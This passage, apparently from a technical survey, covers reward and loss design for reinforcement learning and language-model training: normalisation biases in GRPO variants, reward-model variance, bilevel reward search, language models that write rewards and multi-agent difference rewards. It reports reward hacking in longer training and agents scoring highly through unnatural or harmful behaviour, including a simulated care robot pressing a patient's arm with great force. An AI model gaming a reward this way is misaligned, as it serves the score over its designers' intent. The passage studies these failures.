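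The division also changes what the model maximises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, with large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. On this scale, improving from 1% to 2% on one question counts about four times as much as improving from 50% to 51% on another. Both p and 2 arcsin √p are highest when the model answers every question correctly, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't do that and has to get worse on some questions to improve on others.

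Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and divides the loss by a constant instead of the answer's length. They tested it by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with about the same test accuracy. Since they removed both divisions together, the comparison does not separate their effects.

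DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. Removing a division can also change the size of the loss. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), not dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss nearly three times smaller for a group of eight answers with one correct, while not dividing by the length makes it thousands of times larger.

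Discarding groups with identical scores introduces a bias that neither correction removes. If the model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, a correct answer is 0.01 better than average. But every group of eight that remains contains at least one wrong answer, so each correct answer in it has an advantage of at least 0.125. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without eliminating it. Averaged over all groups, including those with identical scores, where every advantage is zero, advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation are correct except for a constant factor of 7/8.

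### Accurate rewards that barely vary

When no program can check the answers, developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model very slowly, because accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores it gives different answers are.

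Suppose a language model writes answer A or answer B about equally often and almost never writes answer C. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and −1 ranks all three correctly, but it pushes the language model from B towards A 100 times more weakly than the true reward does. Another reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks C above B. It still trains the language model about as fast as the true reward does, because C hardly ever comes up.

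Reward variance measures how much scores differ among the answers the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum applies to raising either the training reward or the true reward.

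They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which real language models do not have. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the example above, that division would remove the difference in speed whenever a group contained only A and B, but it would magnify meaningless score differences just as much.

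Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using RLOO, a method similar to GRPO in which each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other answers. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five other reward models on comparisons labelled with it, varying how many of the compared answers came from the language model itself. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which ranked all answers in the same order but gave them closer scores. All the rewards had the same overall scale.

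| Training reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned half from its own, half from others | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from others' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on answers from the model being trained, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models,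 one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy matters more in longer training. The gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could then fall because of reward hacking. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in training reward for every language model, but it was inaccurate and the gain did not carry over to the true reward.

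These results fit Sorg and colleagues' claim that the designer's own reward can be a poor one for a bounded agent. Here the agent is limited by its learning algorithm, which takes small steps for a limited time and learns only from answers the model already tends to write. As in the optimal reward problem, the best reward depends on the agent. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better for some starting policies and worse for others, and the best of the four public reward models did vary with the language model. A less accurate reward loses its advantage if the system does not learn by gradient steps. When a program instead generates many answers and picks the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

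### Speed and final performance

A loss that looks better after a short run may only be faster. Khatri and colleagues tried to separate speed from final performance in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions and measured its success rate R on 1,000 held-out questions. They then fitted a curve to each run:

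R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. A larger B makes the curve rise more steeply.

They compared DAPO's loss with two others. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token. CISPO caps each token's ratio and uses it only as a fixed weight on the token's log probability. In PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a clipped token stops affecting the gradient, but in CISPO it still affects the gradient with a limited weight.

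Khatri and colleagues first changed one thing at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

| Choice | Effect in the baseline | Effect of undoing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, B falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
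| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference for this model |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens for a question instead of answer by answer | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by the deviation of the whole batch instead of the group | Similar results, also with no division | Similar ceiling |

Ceilings count as similar here if they differ by at most 0.02, which is about how much three repeated runs of ScaleRL varied. So in a well-built recipe, the choice between DAPO and CISPO mainly affected training speed. If both losses reached half their gain with the same amount of computation, CISPO would need 3.0 times that amount to reach 90% of its gain, and DAPO would need 3.5 times.

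The large differences in the baseline probably come from instability as well as the losses. The baseline began to break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers ran over the length limit. More precise arithmetic also helped the baseline more, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratios in the loss.

Poor tuning can also make DAPO look like a fundamentally worse loss, because raising its upper clipping limit first raised the fitted ceiling and then lowered it. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was also insensitive to its limits once they were the right order of magnitude, but some of its runs suddenly collapsed.

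The results for dividing advantages suggest that the difficulty bias matters little for the final success rate, at least in this setting. They are less informative about answer length, because Khatri and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens. Among the settings outside the loss, increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but delayed the halfway point from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours. A designer who compared batch sizes in short runs would have picked the smaller one.

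A ceiling estimated from a short run depends heavily on the choice of curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the curve of Khatri and colleagues with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation and never levels off. Both fitted the training runs almost perfectly, because performance levels off only after more computation than most training budgets allow. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues stayed within that range in their 16,000-hour runs, where they fitted each curve to the first 8,000 hours and checked it against the rest. They did not check the ceilings from their 4,000-hour comparisons in this way.

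## Searching for rewards and losses by testing the trained agent

Khatri and colleagues chose between losses by training a language model with each one and measuring the result. A program can automate this by proposing a reward or loss, training an agent with it, evaluating the agent and using the result to make a better proposal. This is called bilevel search because one search runs inside another. The inner search is an ordinary training run, which looks for a policy that earns a high training reward. The outer search looks for the reward or loss whose trained agent scores best on the evaluation. When the outer search is over rewards, it is a way of solving the optimal reward problem.

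### What each round costs

Let η be the adjustable numbers in the reward or loss, θ*(η) the policy parameters that training with η produces, and J the evaluation score. The outer search looks for the η that maximises J(θ*(η)).

Testing one value of η takes a whole training run and gives a single noisy number, since two runs with the same reward can end differently. Singh and colleagues could try 3,240 rewards because their grid world was tiny. Six weights with ten possible values each give a million candidate rewards. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a comparison of search methods from October 2026, a typical search trains 40 agents, with eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds. For a simulated humanoid robot, one search takes about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU.

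A training run takes less computation if it starts from an agent that already has some skill. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) first train an agent with PPO on the original reward. An evolutionary algorithm then samples a batch of reward parameters, trains a copy of the agent with each, and scores the copies in separate validation environments. The algorithm shifts its sampling towards the parameters that scored well, and the best copy becomes the starting point for the next round. In simulated robot control, the resulting agents did better than ordinary PPO agents in test environments with unfamiliar dynamics, and about as well as agents trained directly in both the training and validation environments.

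This search needs only a score from the validation environments. Usaratniwart and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. Its developer can watch it in a test network but learns only its score on a client's private network. With warm starts, the final agent has learned from a series of rewards, so training a new agent on the last reward alone may not reproduce it.

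### Following the gradient through a planner

If a small change in the reward causes a small change in behaviour, the program can calculate in which direction to change the reward, which a score alone does not show. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg et al., 2010) does this for agents that plan d steps ahead. Such an agent uses its reward to calculate values Q_d(s, a), then takes action a with a probability μ(a|s) proportional to exp(τQ_d(s, a)). A larger τ makes it favour the best action more strongly.

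By the chain rule, the effect of the reward on the evaluation is its effect on the action probabilities, multiplied by the effect of those probabilities on the evaluation. Ordinary policy-gradient methods already estimate how the probabilities affect the evaluation. What remains is how the reward affects the probabilities:

∇ log μ(a|s) = τ [∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ μ(b|s) ∇Q_d(s, b)]

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

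These gradients are with respect to η, b* is the action the planner rates highest in s′, and Q₀ is the immediate reward. The formula for ∇Q_d has the same form as the one for planning, so the agent can compute it while it plans.

Suppose the corridor agent plans with d = 1, so it counts the rewards for its next two steps, and its reward includes a bonus w, initially 0, for each step to the right. In state 0 it cannot see the goal, so it chooses at random. A small increase in w raises the value of stepping right by 1.9 times that increase, because the agent could collect the bonus twice. It raises the value of stepping left by only 0.9 times the increase, so stepping right becomes more probable.

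The evaluation determines whether w should rise. The agent keeps a fading sum z of the gradients ∇ log μ for its recent actions. After each step it adds αrz to η, where α is a step size and r is the designer's reward for that step. When the agent reaches the goal, w tends to rise because the last step before the goal was to the right. The search takes place during one agent's life, without separate training runs.

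Sorg and colleagues proved that, with a fixed model and suitable step sizes, the method converges to a point that is usually a local optimum of the evaluation. They also proved that a reward with a separate number for each observation and action can produce any policy, however wrong the agent's model is. With d = 0, these numbers are the policy's preferences, and the method is an older policy-gradient algorithm. Adjusting the reward is then a way of adjusting the policy, and planning is worthwhile only if it makes the search faster or better.

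It did both in a 3 × 3 foraging world where food was never more than six steps away. Agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead ate considerably more when they adapted their reward than when they kept the designer's. When the reward had a separate number for each observation and action, agents at every planning depth approached the best possible score. When the reward instead used a few features for how recently the agent had visited each place, agents that planned three to five steps ahead approached that score sooner, but those that planned less leveled off below it. When the agents had a wrong model that left out the walls, learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest.

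### Following the gradient through a learning step

The reward influences a learning agent less directly than a planner, because it changes the agent's updates and only the updates change its behaviour. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the gradient approach to such agents by differentiating through one update. Their agent receives the designer's reward plus λ times an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a), which a neural network with weights η computes. Each round has two steps:

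θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_train(θ, η)

η′ = η + β ∇_η J(θ′), where ∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∂θ′/∂η

J_train counts both rewards and J counts only the designer's. With a basic policy gradient, each action a_t in an episode contributes the following to the gradient for η, where the sum runs over the steps i from t onwards:

αλ Σ γ^{i−t} [∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∇_θ log π(a_t|s_t)] ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)

The expression in square brackets is positive if making the action more probable would raise the evaluation. The update then raises the intrinsic rewards that follow the action, which encourages the agent to repeat it.

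For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right. The designer's reward is 1 for right and 0 for left, and η is an extra reward for right that starts at 0. The agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), starting from θ = 0. With α = λ = 1, the exact policy gradient is 0.25(1 + η), so one update gives θ′ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.562. Each unit of η adds 0.25 to θ′, and increasing θ′ raises the evaluation at a rate of about 0.246, so the gradient for η is 0.25 × 0.246 ≈ 0.06. The gradient stays positive however large η becomes, because a larger bonus always speeds up learning here. Zheng and colleagues keep the intrinsic reward between −1 and 1.

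Measuring J(θ′) exactly would require new episodes with the updated policy. To save data, the method reuses the old episodes and corrects for the change in action probabilities. If none of those episodes earns any of the designer's reward, the basic estimate of ∇J is zero and η does not change. The method therefore does not help the corridor agent find the goal for the first time.

A one-step gradient also captures only the effect of a single update. In the grid world where boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life, it would give no credit for learning to open them in the first half.

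Zheng and colleagues added the method to A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 15 Atari games. The new agents outscored A2C alone on all 15, by more than ten percent on nine of them. However, the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers picked the best of 24 settings for it on each game and left A2C at its standard settings. They also tried giving A2C a constant bonus for every step it survived, and the learned rewards did better on 13 games.

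A second experiment is fairer because it used the same settings for five simulated robots. The designer's reward arrived only once every 20 steps, which makes learning harder. Adding intrinsic rewards improved PPO's results for four robots and worsened them for the fifth, the four-legged Ant. For three of the five robots, agents that received only the intrinsic reward did about as well as agents that received both. Nothing else rewarded these agents for moving forward, so the network must have learned to reward much of what the designer's reward was meant to encourage.

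### Following the gradient through a whole training run

To credit a reward for its later effects, a program can differentiate through many updates, but it then has to store all of them. The method of Gupta and colleagues avoids this by looking only at the end of training. Let Δ(θ, η) be the policy gradient under the training reward. If training has converged, Δ is zero. When η changes slightly, the trained θ has to change in a way that keeps Δ at zero, which means that

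∂θ/∂η = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂η.

In the example with a single choice, suppose the agent also gets an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.5. Training now ends at θ = (1 + η)/0.5, so without the extra reward the agent goes right 88% of the time. Each unit of η raises the final θ by 2, so the gradient of the evaluation with respect to η is about 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 at η = 0. This gradient measures how much the extra reward improves the final policy by offsetting the randomness that the entropy bonus causes, whereas the one-step gradient measured how much the extra reward sped up learning.

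Gupta and colleagues used the method to decide how much weight to give a designer's bonuses. The search could reweight the original reward and the bonus in each state, add another learned reward, and change the discount factor used in training. It favoured low discount factors, which work only if the reward gives useful feedback quickly. The table gives evaluation scores in two standard control tasks. The best possible score is 500 in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and about 1 in MountainCar, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill.

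| Task and bonus | Bonus simply added | Bonus adjusted by search |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, for imitating a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, for imitating a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, for imitating a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, for high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The search barely hurt the agent's performance when the bonus was good and restored it when the bonus was bad. In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 in the centre, the search learned to penalise the centre.

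The formula assumes that training converges, but large training runs usually stop earlier. It also includes the inverse of a matrix with one row for each policy parameter. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse without storing the matrix, so time and memory grow only linearly with the number of parameters.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) remove the matrix in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. With an entropy bonus, the ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is now the coefficient of the bonus. This formula shows directly how the ideal policy changes with the reward. They prove that the number of samples needed for an accuracy of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. Making the result ten times as accurate takes about 100 times as many samples, instead of 1,000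 times as many. The gradient is only approximate if the agent's network cannot represent the ideal policy.

### Learning the update rule

The same chain rule applies when η belongs to the loss instead of the reward. In the simplest case, η is a setting such as the training discount, which Gupta and colleagues' method already adjusts. In the most general case, η is the weights of a neural network that replaces the hand-written update rule. This network takes in the agent's recent rewards, actions and predictions and outputs targets for its policy and predictions. The outer search trains the network so that agents using it earn more of the designer's reward.

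A learned reward needs to suit only one task, but an update rule is worth finding only if it also works on others. The outer search therefore trains the rule on many agents in many environments. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025) describes the most successful search of this kind. It reports that the resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on the Atari benchmark, and several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search.

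A learned rule in the form of a neural network is harder to check than a formula. Liu and colleagues found the biases in GRPO by examining its formula. With a neural network, most of the evidence has to come from tests, which only show how the rule performs in the environments tested.

### Language models that write rewards

Gradient methods adjust the numbers in a reward, so someone must first choose its form. Language models made it practical to search over whole reward programs. Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2024, gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the environment. The model writes a batch of rewards as Python functions, and the system trains a policy with each one. The system keeps the reward whose policy scored best and shows the model how each component of that reward changed during training, and the model then writes revised versions.

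*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. The best had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred, which the model adjusted in the next round. Someone reading the code could not have reliably told these rewards apart, so the system trains a separate policy with each one.

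Later methods changed how the search chooses or judges rewards.

| Method | Main change from Eureka |
|---|---|
| REvolve | Keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines their members |
| RF-Agent | Keeps a tree of earlier rewards, so it can return to a promising one |
| R* | Swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers to comparisons of behaviour |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and skips training if it ranks recorded failures above successes |
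| RDA | Has a vision-language model rate images of the agent, so it needs no score |

In all of these methods, the language model that writes the rewards is given earlier results in its prompt but is not trained on them. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains this model too. A small language model with 0.5 billion parameters combines four given measures into a reward formula, and a second language model trains on that formula. The second model's success rate on validation tasks is then the reward for the first. Both models are trained with GRPO.

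In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the four measures were success and the quality of the agent's steps early, midway and late in an attempt. On types of task not seen in training, agents trained on the best formula succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the strongest hand-designed reward, 30.5% for a plain average of the four measures and 29.7% for a reward for success alone. When Cheng and colleagues let the formula change between rounds of a single training run, the success rate rose to 76.4%.

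Finding the fixed formula took 16 rounds of eight shortened training runs, about 40 times as much training as the final agent needed. To test whether training the writer helped, Cheng and colleagues gave other writers the same number of trials on school mathematics problems. The final accuracy was 79.2% with the trained writer, 77.2% with GPT-4o as a fixed writer, 76.5% with random formulas and 75.8% with a reward for correct answers alone. Most of these differences are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison does not show whether a trained small model would beat a current large one.

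When they reversed the sign of one measure so that it penalised correct formatting, the writer learned to give it a negative weight. This shows that the search can correct faulty ingredients, as Gupta and colleagues' search did with faulty bonuses. Both searches could do this because the evaluation was right.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers had tested these methods with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, which made their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards without seeing each environment's hand-written reference reward. The main comparison covers 21 tasks from four sets. Meta-World has robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, MuJoCo has simple simulated robots,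 Assistax has robots that care for a patient, and HumanoidBench has humanoids that walk or crawl.

The comparison included six published methods: Eureka and the five in the table above. REvolve did best on every set except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD trained only about a tenth as much as the others and did worse, but by less than the BIRD team expected.

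Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the human-written reference rewards. Closeness to the reference reward had almost no correlation with an agent's score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo), so a reward does not have to resemble the reference to be useful.

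The BIRD team also varied how Eureka divided a fixed number of trials among rounds. With 16 candidate rewards, writing all of them in a single round did worst on three of the harder Meta-World tasks, which suggests that feedback helps on those tasks. On most of the other tasks, the division made little difference. With 80 candidates, it hardly mattered whether the early or late rounds had more of them.

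The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, on nine tasks with five runs each. Four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of that reward, instead of the last policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

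If "clearly" means that a 95% interval lies entirely above zero, about one useless choice in 40 would meet that standard by luck. Luck could explain one of the four but probably not all of them. The choices without a clear benefit included giving the model tips on reward design, showing it the environment's source code and keeping separate populations of rewards. Separate populations are a central feature of REvolve, the strongest of the six methods, so its success may have other causes. With only nine tasks, though, the test could easily miss a modest benefit.

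Next, the BIRD team tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, stopping when one beat RDA's average success rate by 0.21. This recipe, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA:

- The language model describes its plan before writing the code.
- The system uses the policy from the best point in training.
- The vision-language judge gives scores on a continuous scale.
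- The judge sees measurements of the robot's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward (or by task success on Meta-World) instead of the judge's score. The researchers did not tune it further.

In pairwise comparisons over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. Excluding the seven tasks used during development did not change these ranks. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain because, according to the paper's text, ERA-U ranked above every supervised method except REvolve. The order varied on individual tasks, and an older method had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed.

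The margins of error measure variation between runs on these 21 tasks, not how well the recipes would do on new ones. The two recipes and RDA start each policy from the best one so far, while the other methods train every policy from scratch. Some of ERA-S's lead over REvolve may therefore come from longer training, although warm starts were not among the four choices that clearly helped. The study did not vary the language model, and it covers only robot control.

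### High scores for unnatural behaviour

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two study authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents on how fully the agent completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. On clips that both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

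| Tasks | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations have different causes. In Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the score did because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the patient, so the score was probably the better guide to completion. In HumanoidBench, the score was higher than people's ratings because it rewards upright forward movement, much of which the raters did not regard as walking. Both correlations are imprecise, since HumanoidBench has only two tasks and the interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76.

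Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, so a policy could earn most of the reward without walking or crawling as a person would. The scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, so the reward itself is at fault, not just the policies that the search found. These ratings do not show that earning more reward made the robots less natural, because low-scoring policies looked no more natural, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

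In a more serious case from Assistax, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

A bilevel search cannot correct such faults, because it ranks every reward by its evaluation score. If hopping backwards scores 0.9 and walking normally scores 0.8, a reward that trains the robot to hop will beat one that trains it to walk, and a more thorough search is more likely to find the hopping reward. A designer who tunes a reward by hand may watch the robot and notice the problem. The BIRD team expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as search methods improve, unless the evaluation includes naturalness, but they have not tested this.

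RDA and ERA-U replace the score with a vision-language judge, which avoids the score's faults but introduces the judge's own. For poor and middling policies, the judge's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings were. For high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42, nearly twice that of the human raters. A search that relies on this judge would therefore get its least reliable guidance when choosing between good policies. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when they watched the clips.

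The BIRD team recommend giving judges the measurements a task depends on, such as speed for a walking robot. A force limit in the evaluation would also steer the search away from hurting the patient, but someone has to think of the limit first, as Alice would have had to think of lava.

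## Rewarding the members of a team

When several agents work together, even an evaluation that includes everything the designer cares about gives the team only one score, but each agent learns from its own reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to the shared result. The term also covers working out which of an agent's earlier actions led to a late reward. The agents here all work for one designer, so their evaluations do not conflict, but their rewards still can.

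### Shared and local rewards

The obvious reward for each agent is the team's result. This reward is aligned with the evaluation, because an agent can raise it only by raising the team's result, but it is noisy. Suppose each of 100 agents adds 1 to the team's result if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One agent is trying to learn which of two actions makes it succeed. The other 99 succeed at random half the time, so the team's result varies with a standard deviation of about 5 whatever this agent does. The agent has to try each action about 200 times before the difference of 1 between them equals two standard errors. With 1,000 agents, it would have to try each action about 2,000 times.

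A local reward, given to each agent for its own success, would settle the question after one try of each action. It is safe in this example because the agents do not affect each other, but it can cause problems when they do. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) discusses Overcooked, a simulation in which agents cook and deliver meals together. Agents with badly chosen individual rewards may hoard resources or concentrate on their own subtasks, which leads to blocked corridors and failed handovers.

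### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues at NASA studied this problem in the late 1990s under the name of collectives. They ask that each agent's reward have two properties. The first is factoredness, which means the reward is aligned with the team, so that when only that agent changes its action, its reward rises if and only if the team's result rises. The second is learnability, which means the reward is sensitive to the agent's own action. They measure learnability by dividing the effect of that action on the reward by the effect of everyone else's actions.

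Let z be the actions of all the agents, z₋ᵢ the actions of all except agent i, and G(z) the team's result. Consider any reward of the form

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ).

If only agent i changes its action, D stays the same, so gᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. Every such reward is therefore aligned, and the designer can choose D to make it more sensitive. As *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains, subtracting D leaves the effect of the agent's own action unchanged but can greatly reduce the effect of the others' actions. A natural choice for D is the result the team would have had if agent i had taken some fixed default action c, such as doing nothing:

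gᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c).

This is the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. In the example with 100 agents, the contributions of the other 99 appear in both terms and cancel, leaving the agent's own success or failure. They do not always cancel completely, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, rewards cannot be both aligned for every agent and entirely free of the other agents' influence.

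The three kinds of reward differ clearly when ten agents must cover ten sites and the team's result is the number of sites covered. Suppose two agents go to the same site, leaving one empty, so the team covers nine.

| | Local reward | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two agents at the same site | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Each of the other eight agents | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Removing one of the overlapping agents would still leave nine sites covered, so that agent's difference reward is 9 − 9 = 0. Removing any other agent would leave eight, so that agent gets 9 − 8 = 1. If one of the overlapping agents moves to the empty site, the team's result rises to 10 and the agent's difference reward rises to 1, while its local reward stays at 1.

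But if both overlapping agents move to the empty site at once, the site they left is uncovered and the team's score is back to 9. Alignment covers changes by one agent at a time, so it does not guarantee that simultaneous changes will help. The difference reward also does not divide the team's result among the agents. The ten rewards in the table add up to 8 rather than 9, because the team can do without either one of the overlapping agents but not both.

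Letting the agents choose in turn avoids both problems. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) does this for drones that monitor traffic. Its algorithm optimises the drones' policies one at a time and rewards each drone only for what it adds to the drones before it. In the table's example, the earlier of the two overlapping agents would get 1 and the later one 0, for a total of 9.

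The order can reduce the team's reward, though. If drone A can reach either of two equally valuable roads and drone B only one of them, A may take B's road, leaving B with nothing to add and the team with half of what it could have had. An earlier result shows that the team always gets at least half of the best result when rewards add up over time. Zolfimoselo and colleagues extend this to roads whose value depends on how recently a drone visited them. They guarantee at least (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the best result, where c measures how much visits too old for a drone to remember can reduce the value of a visit now. With a recovery rate of 0.5 per step and a memory of three steps, c is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the guarantee is 46%. The method requires that the drones move independently and that the probabilities of their movements are known.

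### Choosing a night at the bar

*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compares the three kinds of reward on a variant of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth αxe^(−x/6), which is highest with six visitors. The team's result is the total over the week. In one version, α is 1 for every night. In the other, α is 7 for a single night and 0 for the rest.

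Nobody can stay at home, and 168 agents are four times as many as the bar can comfortably hold in a week. When all nights count, the best arrangement is therefore to have six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

The local reward divides each night's value equally among its visitors, so each of x visitors gets αe^(−x/6). When all nights count, this reward is highest on the emptiest night, which encourages the agents to spread out evenly. With 24 agents on each night, the team's result is only 3.1, yet no agent gains by switching. When a single night counts, only that night gives a reward above zero, so every agent does best by going then, however crowded it is.

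An agent's difference reward is the value of the night it attended minus the value that night would have had without that agent. If six agents attend the only night that counts, each gets 0.24. If a seventh joins them, all seven get −0.19, so the seventh would do better attending a night that doesn't count, where it would get 0.

Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night. After attending a night, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It tended to pick nights with high estimates, and its choices became less random over time. Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning settings for all three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs.

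| Reward | One night counts | All nights count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Poor, and worse with training | Poor, and worse with training |
| Shared | Best result after 1,250 weeks | Best result after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference | Best result more than 4 times sooner | Best result more than 30 times sooner |

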